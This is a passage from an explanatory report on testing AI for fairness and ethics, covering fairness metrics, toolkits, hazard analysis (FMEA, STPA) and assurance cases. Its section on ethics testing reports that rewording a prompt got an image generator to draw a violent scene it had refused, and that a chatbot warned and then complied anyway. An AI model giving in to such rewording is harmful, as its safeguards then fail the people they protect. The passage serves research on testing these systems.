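Suppose the bank decides that a ratio of 0.79 is unacceptable and approves another 120 people from group B, so that each group gets 560 loans. If it picked them at random from the people the model had rejected, about 17 would repay and 103 would not. The bank would then meet demographic parity but no longer meet equalised odds, because it would approve 37% of the people in group B who would not repay, compared with 20% in group A. Lowering the model's cutoff for group B would probably work better than picking at random, but some of the extra borrowers would still default.

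Each measure has a reasonable argument behind it. Equalised odds treats people who would behave alike the same way, whichever group they belong to. A supporter of demographic parity could answer that group B may repay less often because employers pay its members less, so a bank that takes repayment rates as given passes the disadvantage on. Someone who worries about debt might care most about predictive parity, since 27% of approved borrowers in group B default, compared with only 14% in group A. The bank can't settle by calculation which of these people is right. When it picks a measure, it decides whose complaint will count as a failure, which is an ethical decision even if an engineer makes it by accepting the software's default setting.

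Software engineers have mostly studied one part of this decision. Valença and de Souza Santos compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 works on algorithms from fields such as law and sociology. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how a system distributes its results, and 19 of them also treated it as a formal property of the system. The works from the human sciences focused more on history, inequality and power. The researchers had planned to identify the measures used in both groups of works, but dropped the question for the human sciences because it didn't fit that literature. Someone from those fields might ask why group B repays less often, which none of the five measures can explain.

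### Changing one attribute

A fairness test can also look at individual applications. The engineer copies 10,000 old applications, switches the applicant's recorded sex in each copy, runs both sets through the model and counts how many decisions change. She doesn't need to know who repaid, because she is only checking whether each pair of decisions matches.

A model will pass this test if the engineer has deleted the column for sex, because the copies are then identical to the originals and no decision changes. The model may still use gaps in people's job histories as a stand-in for sex. Counterfactual fairness, another measure on Valença and de Souza Santos's list, requires that the prediction stay the same if the person's protected attribute had been different. On a strict reading, the engineer must then change more than the column for sex. A woman who took two years off to look after a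 child might not have done so had she been a man, so her job history would have to change too. To write that test, the engineer needs a theory of how sex affects careers, which other people may well dispute.

Testers call the source of the right answer an oracle. For a program that adds up a column of figures, the oracle is arithmetic. For a loan model's accuracy, it is the repayment record, at least for people who received loans. Fairness often has no oracle because people disagree about the right answer, so testers have no agreed answer to check the system's output against. They call this the oracle problem.

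Testers who don't know the correct output can still change one attribute of the input and compare the two outputs. This is a form of metamorphic testing, in which testers specify how two outputs should relate without specifying what either should be. But both outputs can be wrong in the same way. For example, a model that refuses every applicant would pass a test that requires the same decision in both cases. Someone also has to justify the expected relation. A model that estimates the risk of breast cancer should change its answer when the patient's sex changes, and altering it to pass a test that forbade this would make it worse.

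### Testing systems that generate content

The oracle problem is harder for generative AI because it produces text, images or code, and so has far more possible outputs than "approve" and "refuse". In *Ethics Testing* (2026), Tan, Wang and Li extend fairness testing to such systems. They think researchers have concentrated on discrimination between groups and neglected other wrongs, such as harmful content and violations of intellectual property.

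Their method starts with an ethical principle from a list of 17 that other researchers compiled from published guidelines. The principle gives testers a set of criteria, and they can measure how many their tests cover. For "do no harm", the criteria might be 13 types of harmful content, ranging from scams to doxing (publishing someone's private details). Testers collect keywords for each type, so ten per type would give them 130 starting keywords. They then use a fixed rule to insert a keyword into an innocent prompt. The system should respond with a warning. This expectation replaces the missing oracle, because the tester only has to check whether the warning appeared.

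Tan and colleagues tried the idea in five small case studies. They asked a chatbot to rename a piece of code with a violent phrase, and it did so without comment. When they asked it to put the phrase into a message that the program would display, it warned them that the content might break its rules but still made the change. An image generator issued a warning when they asked for a father violently hitting a boy, but it drew the scene when they asked for a father who hits a ball and then hits a boy. Small changes of wording like these are easy to generate automatically, which gives the method an advantage over having a person invent prompts one at a time.

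The paper announces three challenges for ethics testing and then lists four:

1. Ethics testing draws on several disciplines that understand ethics differently, which makes it hard to agree on requirements.
2. Established measures of software quality leave ethics out. Tan and colleagues point to the international standard ISO/IEC 25010 and its eight characteristics, such as reliability and security. (A 2023 revision added safety.)
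3. Testers lack systematic strategies. A fairness test can swap one group for another, but harmful content takes so many forms that the number of possible tests is enormous.
4. Testers have no oracle for generated content, which may combine an image or some code with an explanation in words.

Their own method only partly meets the fourth challenge, because somebody still has to decide which words deserve a warning. A programmer building a filter for threats has to type threats into her code. Tan and colleagues cite "Scroll of Genocide", a computer game item whose name a developer had criticised as unethical, though plenty of players would disagree. A company could pass the tests by making its system warn about every violent word. This would exasperate novelists and history teachers, but the method would not count it as a failure. As written, the rule also requires only a warning, so the chatbot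 that gave a warning and then complied would pass.

The case studies show that such tests can find failures, but not how common the failures are, because they rely on a handful of prompts and some of the systems are now several years old. One request for a video appears twice in the paper, once producing a violent clip and once a warning. Generative systems often respond differently to the same prompt, so a useful test record would give the number of attempts and the share that failed. AI laboratories run much larger sets of tests before they release a model.

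### How engineers use fairness toolkits

An engineer can run the tests in the table with a fairness toolkit, a downloadable software library that computes the measures and can also adjust a model to improve its scores. Two well-known examples are Fairlearn, which Microsoft began and volunteers now maintain, and IBM's AI Fairness 360, which offered more than 70 measures by 2022. IBM recommended its toolkit only for a narrow range of problems, such as allocating resources or assessing risk where the protected groups are well defined.

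In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched people use both toolkits. The 11 participants had encountered fairness problems while working in industry but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each built a model to predict which pupils at Portuguese secondary schools needed extra tutoring. They then explored the toolkits for about half an hour and used one of them, thinking aloud as they worked.

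Seven participants removed or ignored sensitive attributes such as sex, and none of them considered whether other data might serve as proxies for those attributes. Most participants copied code straight from the toolkits' tutorials, and only one tried to work out what the choice of measure or sensitive attribute would imply.

The toolkits also influenced what people built. Of the seven participants who had set out to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, five switched to sorting pupils into categories when they saw that the toolkits supported this better. The change could affect who gets help, because a school that only has pass-or-fail predictions can't tell a pupil who will narrowly fail from one who is far behind, so it can't start with the weakest. Two participants objected to letting the toolkit determine the problem.

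The participants said they would work the same way at their jobs, where time is also short. However, a short session with an unfamiliar tool can make people look clumsy, and they may have hurried because the researchers were waiting. In a survey Deng and colleagues ran for the 2022 study, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness.

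For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners while they worked on models for healthcare. Twenty had used a fairness toolkit before. The other ten first planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and worked on a second, similar task.

Twelve of the 30 participants took the toolkits at face value. They ran every measure and declared the model satisfactory if it reached certain values on measures they had often picked arbitrarily. Experience seemed to help, since this group included six of the ten newcomers but only two of the eleven most experienced participants. The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues describes these people as trying to justify their models falsely, but the original study describes them as trusting the software too much rather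 than setting out to deceive anyone.

Misuse of the measures can be serious even when no one means to deceive. An engineer who ran all five on the loan model might report three passes and two failures, which sounds tolerable. But the three passes amount to two, because equalised odds combines equal opportunity and predictive equality. If she left out the two failures because she didn't understand them, the head of lending would see only passes. Test-driven ethics also involves several tests of each principle, but the article calls for people to choose the tests for a reason and to discuss the ones that fail.

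The toolkits also helped the ten newcomers, who did not naturally think about fairness before the tutorial. Afterwards they discussed who might suffer from the model's mistakes, and weighed fairness measures against accuracy and against each other, though sometimes superficially. One said the toolkit had made them realise that "there's bias everywhere". Balayn and colleagues found no evidence that the toolkits changed how people thought about harms other than unfair outputs, or about whether the hospital should use a model for this purpose at all.

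The study also provides some evidence that discussing test results helps. Ten participants had learned about fairness through contact with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines, and all ten chose measures that suited the case. About half of those who had learned mainly from code looked at every measure without considering what it meant. Discussion may not explain this difference, because people who attend workshops on AI ethics may have been more careful from the start. The interview was also a discussion, and one newcomer said the researchers' questions did more than the toolkit to change their mind, so the improvement between the two tasks can't be attributed to the toolkits alone.

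### What later studies found

According to Deng and colleagues' review, few practitioners knew the toolkits well before 2022, whereas in research since 2023, practitioners use them at work and adapt them to their own products. In one study it covers, Voria and colleagues found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their employer supported it. Some teams now look for bias in their training data while they are still deciding what problem the model should solve. This is closer to Winfield's advice that inspection at the end cannot add quality.

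Understanding has improved much less. The review finds similar confusion in studies from 2021 to 2025. In interviews by Cinca and colleagues (2025), for example, people who wanted to use fairness toolkits often could not explain how equal opportunity differs from disparate impact, a measure that compares overall approval rates. The loan model passes one of those measures and fails the other. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025), which also drew on interviews, found no common standard among 30 developers in what they worried about or what they did about it. A new engineer at the bank might well test its model differently from her predecessor unless the requirement specified which measure to use.

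Generative AI has made this harder. The review reports that practitioners struggle to define a fair output when a system can produce almost anything and the people it affects are hard to identify. Most toolkits were designed for decisions like the bank's. People who work on chatbots want to test whole conversations for problems such as emotional manipulation or an inappropriate tone, but standard fairness libraries largely lack such tests.

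Some researchers have responded by making the tools easier to use. In *Bita*, Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) observe that many fairness-testing tools are poorly documented, depend on software that no longer works, and assume machine-learning expertise that professional testers often lack. Bita is a chatbot that draws on a collection of fairness research to answer testers' questions. A tester describes a system or uploads a test plan, and the chatbot suggests what might be missing. When the researchers gave it a plan for testing a sign-language translator, it flagged the lack of older signers and of variation in signing speed.

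These suggestions are sensible, and a tester could act on them the same day. But Johnson and colleagues tried Bita only in simulated scenarios based on two products, so they can't show that testers who use it find more unfairness or choose better measures. An assistant that explains the difference between equalised odds and demographic parity could prevent some of the mistakes seen in the toolkit studies. It could also become one more tool that people take at face value, particularly if they ask it which measure to use and copy the answer.

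Another response is to design tools together with the people who will use them. Of the 161 studies in the review, 19 proposed a tool for a particular application, industry or stage of development, and many of these tools came out of work with practitioners. For the bank, such a tool might show the five measures for its own loans, include a sentence on who loses when each one fails, and run only after somebody has recorded which measure the bank chose and why.

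## What do hazard analysis and assurance cases add to testing?

The bank has a fairness test because somebody had already thought that women might be treated unfairly. Safety engineers also have methods for finding problems nobody has thought of yet. One is hazard analysis, a structured search for the conditions under which a system could cause harm, which gives a team a list of things to prevent or test. An assurance case comes later and is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true in a stated setting. It lets a reader judge whether the test results justify releasing the product.

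Hazard analysis and assurance cases both give engineers definite steps to follow, and hazard analysis finds problems that testing the model's outputs would miss. There is much less evidence that either method changes products, and almost none that either reduces harm.

### Scoring failures with FMEA

Engineers have used Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, first on military equipment and later on the space shuttle and American nuclear plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe it in seven steps, which the bank could follow like this:

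1. List everything the lending system has to do, such as estimating the chance of repayment and telling refused applicants why.
2. For each function, write down the ways it could go wrong. These are the failure modes.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely the failure is to occur, again from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that could reveal the failure, and give it a detection score from 1 to 10.
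6. Multiply the three scores to get the Risk Priority Number (RPN).
7. Decide what to do about each failure, starting with the highest RPN.

In common usage, a detection score of 10 means that the controls will almost certainly miss the failure. Rismani and colleagues reverse the scale, giving the highest score to the failures that people are most likely to catch. This looks like a slip, because they also say that a higher RPN means a higher risk. On their scale, a failure that the bank was sure to catch would have ten times the RPN of an otherwise identical one that it was sure to miss.

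Suppose the bank's team scores two possible failures, using the common scale:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses postcodes as a hidden proxy for race | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| The refusal letter confuses the applicant | 3 | 8 | 3 | 72 |

The team thinks a proxy for race would do grave harm, but that it is unlikely and existing checks would probably reveal it. The letter confuses people every day, but it does less harm, and customers who phone to complain will soon expose the problem. The two failures get the same RPN, so the bank would give racial discrimination the same priority as a confusing letter.

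The multiplication causes this. The scores rank failures, but nobody has established that a 9 is three times as bad as a 3, or that a threefold difference in severity should cancel out a threefold difference in frequency. Twenty-four combinations of scores multiply to 72, and one of them describes a trivial fault (severity 1) that happens constantly and usually escapes notice. Small disagreements can also change the result substantially. If a colleague scores the proxy's occurrence at 4 instead of 2, its RPN doubles to 144.

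The bank could avoid the worst of this by requiring action on every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. The American and German car industries' joint handbook of 2019 went further and replaced the RPN with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

The list of failures is probably more useful than the ranking. The fairness test doesn't cover the refusal letter, and a team that tested only the model would never have looked at the letter. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a version called AI-FMEA, which links each failure to its typical causes, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. Some of the failures it covers have causes that a mechanical engineer might not look for, such as a change in the documents that an AI system consults, or staff who don't know whom to tell when something goes wrong.

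But FMEA starts from functions that fail. When the man in the earlier example repaid his loan by falling behind on his rent, every function worked, so analysts could easily leave his case off the list.

### Following the bank's decisions with STPA

In the early 2000s, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed a different account of accidents, arguing that safety depends on how people, machines and organisations interact. She and John Thomas developed a four-step method of hazard analysis based on this account, called System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA for AI.

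**Losses and hazards.** The analyst begins by identifying the people who have a stake in the system, including borrowers like the man who lost his flat, and what each of them could lose. An applicant could lose access to credit that she would have repaid, a borrower could lose his home, and the bank could lose money. A hazard is a condition that could lead to one of these losses and that the bank can help prevent. The bank can't control rents, but it can avoid making loans whose repayments exceed what the borrower has left after rent.

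The analyst then draws a diagram of the control structure, which shows who or what controls what. The head of lending sets the model's cutoff and approves each release. The modelling team chooses the data and trains the model. The model sends recommendations to branch staff, who make the final decision. Downward arrows show these control actions, and upward arrows show feedback, such as test results and repayment records.

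The missing arrows can be the most informative. The modelling team learns from repayment records about every customer who defaults, but it gets no information about the applicants the bank wrongly rejected. Branch staff may write their reasons for overruling the model in files that the modelling team never sees.

The diagram also has to show how much power the model has in practice. One of the systems that Rismani and colleagues studied warns doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The doctor is formally in charge, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on the warning, the software effectively controls the doctor. The same would be true at the bank if staff needed a manager's permission to override the model.

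**Unsafe control actions.** For each arrow pointing down, the analyst considers four ways in which the action could create a hazard. For the staff's power to overrule the model, the answers might be these:

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The model refuses a nurse because agency shifts look like unstable work, and staff who have seen her contract let the refusal stand. |
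| Somebody takes it when they shouldn't | The model approves a woman who has just returned from maternity leave, and staff refuse her. |
| The timing is wrong | Staff reverse a mistaken refusal after the applicant has already borrowed elsewhere at a much higher rate. |
| It goes on too long or stops too soon | Staff are still applying extra caution from the last recession, years after it ended. |

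**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst works out why somebody would do each of these things. The staff who refuse the woman back from maternity leave may believe that the model ignores gaps in employment, and so mark her down for a gap it has already counted. In STPA's terms, they have an incorrect mental model. They may never find out that the women they refuse would have repaid, which is a missing feedback loop. Or their belief may have been correct until March, when the modelling team retrained the model and nobody updated the staff handbook. In this last kind of scenario, a system's abilities change faster than the safeguards around it, which Rismani and colleagues consider distinctive of AI.

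Each scenario leads to a requirement that people can check. The bank could require that staff record a reason whenever they overrule the model, that the modelling team receive those records every month, and that nobody release a retrained model until the handbook matches it.

A test of the model's outputs would not have led to any of these requirements. Suppose the modelling team improves the model until it approves 88% of the women and 88% of the men who would repay. The model now passes its fairness test with a gap of zero. But if staff overturn one in ten of those approvals for women and one in fifty for men, the bank lends to only 79% of these women and 86% of these men. That seven-point gap is worse than the five-point gap that made the original model fail.

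Planning backwards from the result the bank wants, as Hallamaa and Kalliokoski recommend, would also have drawn attention to the branch staff. STPA is slower but more thorough, because the analyst has to go through every arrow and then explain how each mistake could happen.

Besides the sepsis warning, which researchers are developing in the Netherlands, Rismani and colleagues analysed a Canadian system that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams and found that STPA's steps worked for AI with some changes. One change was to count losses such as privacy, comfort and creative diversity alongside injury and death. Another was to narrow "use of the image generator" to producing and sharing a particular storyboard, because people can use the generator for almost anything and the original phrase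 was too vague to analyse. A company that sells a general-purpose model can't narrow its customers' uses so easily.

These case studies show that a determined analyst can use STPA on AI systems, but they provide less evidence about whether it is worth the effort. The lead author carried out all three analyses, and for the insulin system alone she met two researchers every month for eight months. She then checked whether the hazards made sense by comparing them with published research and experts' knowledge. The study did not compare STPA with another method, so an equally patient analyst with no method might have found many of the same hazards.

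### First reactions from practitioners

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 people at six companies what they thought of FMEA and STPA. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and none had a background in safety engineering. Only two were engineers, and the others were researchers, advisers and managers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then about ten minutes discussing it.

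Participants liked the structure. Their own methods combined brainstorming, literature searches and new tests for each project, and many wanted something more systematic. One research scientist said that spelling out failure modes and their causes would be really useful for machine learning, where nobody had formalised it well. Participants liked STPA because it starts with the people affected and treats a model as part of a larger decision-making process.

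Participants had three doubts about FMEA. Even the first step is hard to complete, because large models don't divide neatly into functions. The method also doesn't direct anyone to consider the society in which people will use the product. Finally, the occurrence score requires a forecast that participants often felt unable to make, and a 5 entered without one presents a guess as a measurement. When a risk depends on how a whole society responds to a product, one researcher said, "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely".

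Participants worried about where to draw the boundary in STPA and whether arrows could represent social relations accurately. STPA also seemed to need more training and more cooperation between teams, and participants wanted concrete evidence that it worked before they invested in it.

The most serious doubt about both methods was whether they would work within companies as they are. A product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person. Neither method would change the incentives for product teams, who earned rewards for launching things, or give power to ethics reviewers, who often couldn't act on what they found.

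The participants gave their first impressions of a short explanation. They talked through how they might apply the steps to a system they knew, but did not carry out an analysis. Their answers suggest that the methods could help people who already specialise in ethical risk to organise their work. The sample included only two engineers, so the study offers very little evidence about whether ordinary engineers would know how to use the methods.

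Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, reached a more sceptical view a few months earlier. They interviewed eight people who worked on complex systems, advised companies that did, or taught software engineering. All eight thought considering hazards was important, but only one described a formal process that their company tracked, and even that person struggled to keep it up to date with product development. Formal analysis was mostly limited to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets, and one company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it.

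Several of the study's examples concern people who had tried to introduce or teach hazard analysis. One participant had developed a new method and taken it to a company, which liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. A consultant's client had trouble training staff in STPA. An instructor taught students a related method and saw no sign that they used it afterwards. In another team, a designer missed the discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although designers may know most about how customers will misunderstand a product.

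Martelaro and colleagues also found that some organisations avoid looking for hazards in case they become liable for what they find. Their concern is understandable, because if the bank's FMEA table lists racial discrimination with no action beside it, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the table as evidence against the bank. One company created a better incentive by paying employees a bonus if a failure they had reported later occurred.

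Eight people are too few to establish how common any of this is, and Martelaro and colleagues had to approach 37 to find them. The participants probably cared about hazards more than most people in the industry do, so the situation across the industry in 2022 may have been worse than the one they described.

### Do two analysts find the same hazards?

In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) adapted preliminary hazard analysis, a simpler relative of these methods that engineers use before they have a detailed design. They report results from applying it to hiring at a European machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a Swiss university school with about 150.

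For each employer, the researchers interviewed human resources staff, drew a diagram of the hiring process and asked the staff to correct it. Two analysts separately marked possible sources of unfairness on printed copies, then compared notes and agreed on a final list. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the university.

A fairness test on a model would have missed nearly all of the 29 hazards, because only four involved AI, which both employers used to write recruitment material. For example, if the university uses a language model to write its interview questions, candidates who practise with the same model may have an advantage. The other 25 hazards concerned people and procedures, such as job descriptions written with a favourite candidate in mind, or tired reviewers who judge the last applications differently from the first. At both employers, nobody was responsible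 for checking that staff followed the hiring procedure consistently.

The two analysts often disagreed about what to mark. At the manufacturer, one found 9 hazards and the other found 13, with only 7 in common. At the university, they found 9 and 11, with 6 in common. After discussion they kept every hazard that either had found. An organisation that employed a single analyst could easily have missed a third of them.

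The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. At the manufacturer, the second analyst found 7 of the first analyst's 9 hazards, or 78%. If they found the same share of all the hazards there, their 13 imply a total of about 17, two more than the final list. The university's figures also imply about 17, three more than its list. These estimates are probably too low, because they assume that every hazard is equally easy to find, when both analysts will tend to spot the obvious ones and overlook the obscure ones. An academic had asked "how do we detect biases we don't know about?" in an earlier discussion group about the method.

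Broccia and colleagues rank hazards with a table instead of multiplying scores, but their method has the same problem as FMEA. It rates both a rare "critical" hazard and a "low" one built into the process as medium risks. They did not test whether different analysts would give the same ratings, and they say working out how to calibrate the ratings will need a separate study.

The human resources staff were impressed. They confirmed that the hazards were relevant and most of the proposed remedies appropriate, though they expected some obstacles. This is encouraging, but the manufacturer's view came from one director in a 30-minute session, which allowed two minutes per hazard. The study ended with these sessions, so it can't show whether either employer changed how it hires or whether any candidate was treated more fairly. Researchers did the analysis, so the study also doesn't show that the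 employers' own staff could have done it.

### Arguing that a system is good enough

Once the bank has a list of hazards and a set of test results, somebody has to decide whether they justify using the model. Safety engineers use an assurance case to make that decision. The British offshore oil industry adopted safety cases, the original kind of assurance case, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, and regulators in aviation, defence and healthcare often rely on them before approving a system.

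An assurance case has three main parts. The claim states what the writer wants to establish, and in what setting. The evidence consists of things like test results and records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the bank, a short version might be:

- **Claim:** When our branches decide on personal loans, women who would repay are about as likely as men who would repay to get one.
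- **Argument:** The model treats the two groups alike, branch staff do not undo this, and we will notice if either of these things changes.
- **Evidence:** A fairness test of the current model, an analysis of the cases in which staff overruled it, and monthly reports on both.

*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) describes six steps for writing an assurance case. The writer identifies the claim, defines its terms and setting, chooses a line of argument, explains the basis for it, works it out in detail and attaches the evidence. Engineers often draw the result as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, using a notation that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

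Writing the argument down exposes its weak points. A test log entry of "passed" doesn't show that the fairness test left out everyone the bank refused. In the assurance case, the bank has to state its assumption that including those applicants would not change the result, so an auditor or a campaigner can challenge it. New evidence might still defeat any argument in the case.

Burr and Leslie extend assurance cases from safety to goals such as fairness and explainability. They think datasheets and audits are useful but tend to come too late to influence a team's important choices. They want the team to build the case throughout the project, with the people the system will affect. They believe this participation gives the case its moral legitimacy and helps prevent ethics washing.

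What hazard analysis and assurance cases add to testing depends on how much power the participants have. The organisation that wants to release a product usually writes or pays for the assurance case, so it has an incentive to look for favourable evidence. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers it should have revealed. A bank that is already sure its model is fair could make the same mistake.

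#### A template built on principles

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) offer a reusable template, PRAISE, in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. It uses the four principles of medical ethics that Mittelstadt thought were a poor fit for AI, and adds transparency in a supporting role. Its top-level claim is that using the system is ethically acceptable, which they define as meaning that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

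To support this claim, the writer makes a separate argument about each principle:

1. **Doing good:** list who benefits from the system, and how.
2. **Avoiding unjustified harm:** list the risks that remain after the team has reduced them, and who bears them.
3. **Respecting autonomy:** list the ways in which the system limits people's control over their own lives.
4. **Justice:** use these lists to argue that the benefits, risks and limits are distributed fairly among everyone affected.

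Their example is an imaginary driverless taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station. Passengers get cheaper and more convenient journeys, and the operator makes money. Pedestrians may get cleaner air, but they share the road with the taxis even if they never ride in one. The justice argument has to show why the service is acceptable from the pedestrians' point of view too.

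The template would help the bank see who benefits from the model and who is harmed by it, which its fairness test does not cover. Successful applicants get quicker decisions and the bank saves money, while people whom the model wrongly refuses get nothing and are harmed by its mistakes. The bank would need a reason why those people could not reasonably object. That reason would be much stronger if they could appeal to someone with the time and authority to reconsider, so writing the case might lead the bank to set up an appeal.

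Porter and colleagues accept that principles are not enough to guarantee ethical AI, and claim only that principles can make a credible contribution once they are worked into a practical framework. Their template answers part of the complaint that principles are too abstract, because it tells the writer which lists to make and what to argue from them. But the argument depends mostly on the word "reasonably", because anyone can object to a decision and the bank has to judge which objections are reasonable. Porter and colleagues want affected people to help write and check each case, which would make it harder for the bank to dismiss its critics, but engineers still couldn't run a test to determine which objections are reasonable.

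#### From hazards to requirements in E-LENS

Zhou and Chen join the two methods together in *E-LENS* (2025). They use a version of STPA to produce ethical requirements, then build an assurance case to show that a system meets them. Their worked example is transparency, for which they identify eight losses and eleven hazards. One chain runs as follows:

1. **Loss:** users cannot get an understandable explanation of why the system made a particular choice.
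2. **Hazard:** the explanation is wrong.
3. **Possible cause:** the system generated it from unsuitable data.
4. **Requirement:** the data used for checking explanations must resemble the data that the system meets in use.
5. **Check:** a test of the system from the outside, without looking at how it works.

An engineer could act on this requirement, and anyone who later wondered why it existed could trace it to the loss. This is one of the more complete answers to the complaint that principles don't tell engineers what to do.

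But the content of the chain matters as well as its length. Four of the eight losses are losses of documentation. In STPA, a loss is the loss of something that a person values, and a rejected applicant values records of how the bank trained its model only for what they might have helped her prove. Another requirement in the same group is that the system should display how faithful its explanations are, meaning how well they reflect the factors that determined the decision. It sets no minimum, so a system could display a very low score beside every explanation and still comply.

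Zhou and Chen built the method into a web application and present a recruitment system as a case study of its effectiveness. The company that supplies the AI answers a list of questions. An ethics expert comments on each answer until satisfied, and the question then turns green. The software then produces a report. The case study describes how people would use the application but gives no figures on whether they found problems, fixed them or treated candidates more fairly.

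### Outsiders assess two real systems

If the bank can't be trusted to argue its own case, it could ask someone else to examine its work. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* and tried it on two real systems. They use "assurance" as accountants do, to mean an examination of both how an organisation works and what it produces. As they define it, an audit mainly covers results and is more likely to end in blame.

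The outside assessor interviews everyone with a role in the system, from the organisation's leaders to the people it affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a grid to rate each stage of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for how the team worked and what it achieved. The final report gives an overall grade and recommends improvements. One possible grade is that the organisation gave too little access for an assessment, so an organisation at least can't earn a good grade by withholding information.

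The first trial was at a large private company, with a tool that labelled business documents. The researchers interviewed four people and learned that the company had built the tool largely because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. Its designer said the team was "building something that no one was asking for". There was little evidence that the tool was technically feasible, and nobody had properly consulted the employees who would use it.

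The second was at a public agency testing a tool to help allocate housing assistance, where the researchers interviewed seven people. One future user of the tool wanted to know how it would affect people in need of housing, but had no way to find out. Because the tool had passed through three development teams, much of the knowledge about early decisions was gone. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can do only one assessment, it should probably do it at the start.

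These are important problems, and a fairness test would not have found them. But the first trial was an easy test of the method because the company had already abandoned the tool, and it is much easier to say what was wrong with a project after it has failed. The researchers also used the trial's findings to design the rating grid and revise the interview questions, so it was only partly a test of the method. The housing trial was a better test, but the researchers were still applying their own method, and they did not interview anyone who needed housing.

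Six experts in AI assurance and governance also gave their opinions after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the process was sound and easy for professionals to learn. One could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with volunteering for it. A centre sponsored by the accounting firm PwC helped fund the research, and accounting firms stand to gain if AI assurance becomes normal practice.

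Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say they did not collect the data, performance records or documents needed to assess what the two systems produced. Their trials show that outsiders can use the process to find problems in an organisation, but they did not check whether anyone fixed those problems or whether the people affected by the systems were better off.

### What a convincing trial would need

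Kim and colleagues say that showing their process works would take a randomised study lasting several years. Researchers would use the process to diagnose a system's problems, help the organisation fix them, and later check whether the system had improved more than those at organisations that did something else. The research described here includes no such study of FMEA, STPA or assurance cases as methods of AI ethics.

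A large bank could run a smaller version. Suppose it has 40 teams that build models for loans, insurance and fraud detection. It could choose 20 at random to carry out an STPA before their next release, and give the other 20 the same number of hours to look for problems in any way they liked. The hours need to be equal because any team that spends weeks thinking about who might get hurt will probably find something, and the bank would otherwise mistake the effect of the extra time for an effect of STPA.

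The bank could first ask outside experts, who do not know which teams used STPA, to judge the hazards on each list. That would show whether the method helps people find serious problems. The bank could then check release records to see whether the teams changed their products and, after a year or two, customers' results to see whether fewer people came to harm. With 20 teams on each side, the trial would detect only large effects on customers.

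Rismani and colleagues credit safety engineering with significantly reducing accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. This is a good reason to try the methods on AI, but it doesn't show which parts of safety engineering reduced accidents. They also point out that industries such as medical devices and cars adopted it alongside new regulation and changes in how companies were organised. Martelaro and colleagues cite safety researchers who question the usefulness of some hazard analysis methods even in their original industries, because it is unclear whether and how professionals use them.

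## How do AI developers test language models and agents for ethical conduct?

The bank's loan model makes one kind of decision, so a short list of requirements can cover most of what it does. But a language model such as GPT-5 or Claude will discuss almost anything with almost anyone. Its developer has to decide in advance how it should respond to a frightened teenager, a customer who wants a refund, or a programmer who asks it to delete files.

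A few developers have published these decisions in behaviour documents. Testers can use such a document as the bank's engineer uses the fairness requirement. It also eases the oracle problem, because testers can look up the answer the developer wants, though the document doesn't establish whether the developer is right to want it.

### Behaviour documents

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a formal framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and behave safely. The Spec's rules have different levels of authority, the lowest of which OpenAI calls a guideline. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises that customisation in ChatGPT and its other consumer products should never override a rule above that level, except where the law requires it.

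Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude directs it, among other things, to avoid drastic or irreversible actions. Alan Chan counted only two companies with such documents, including Anthropic, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Microsoft followed with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

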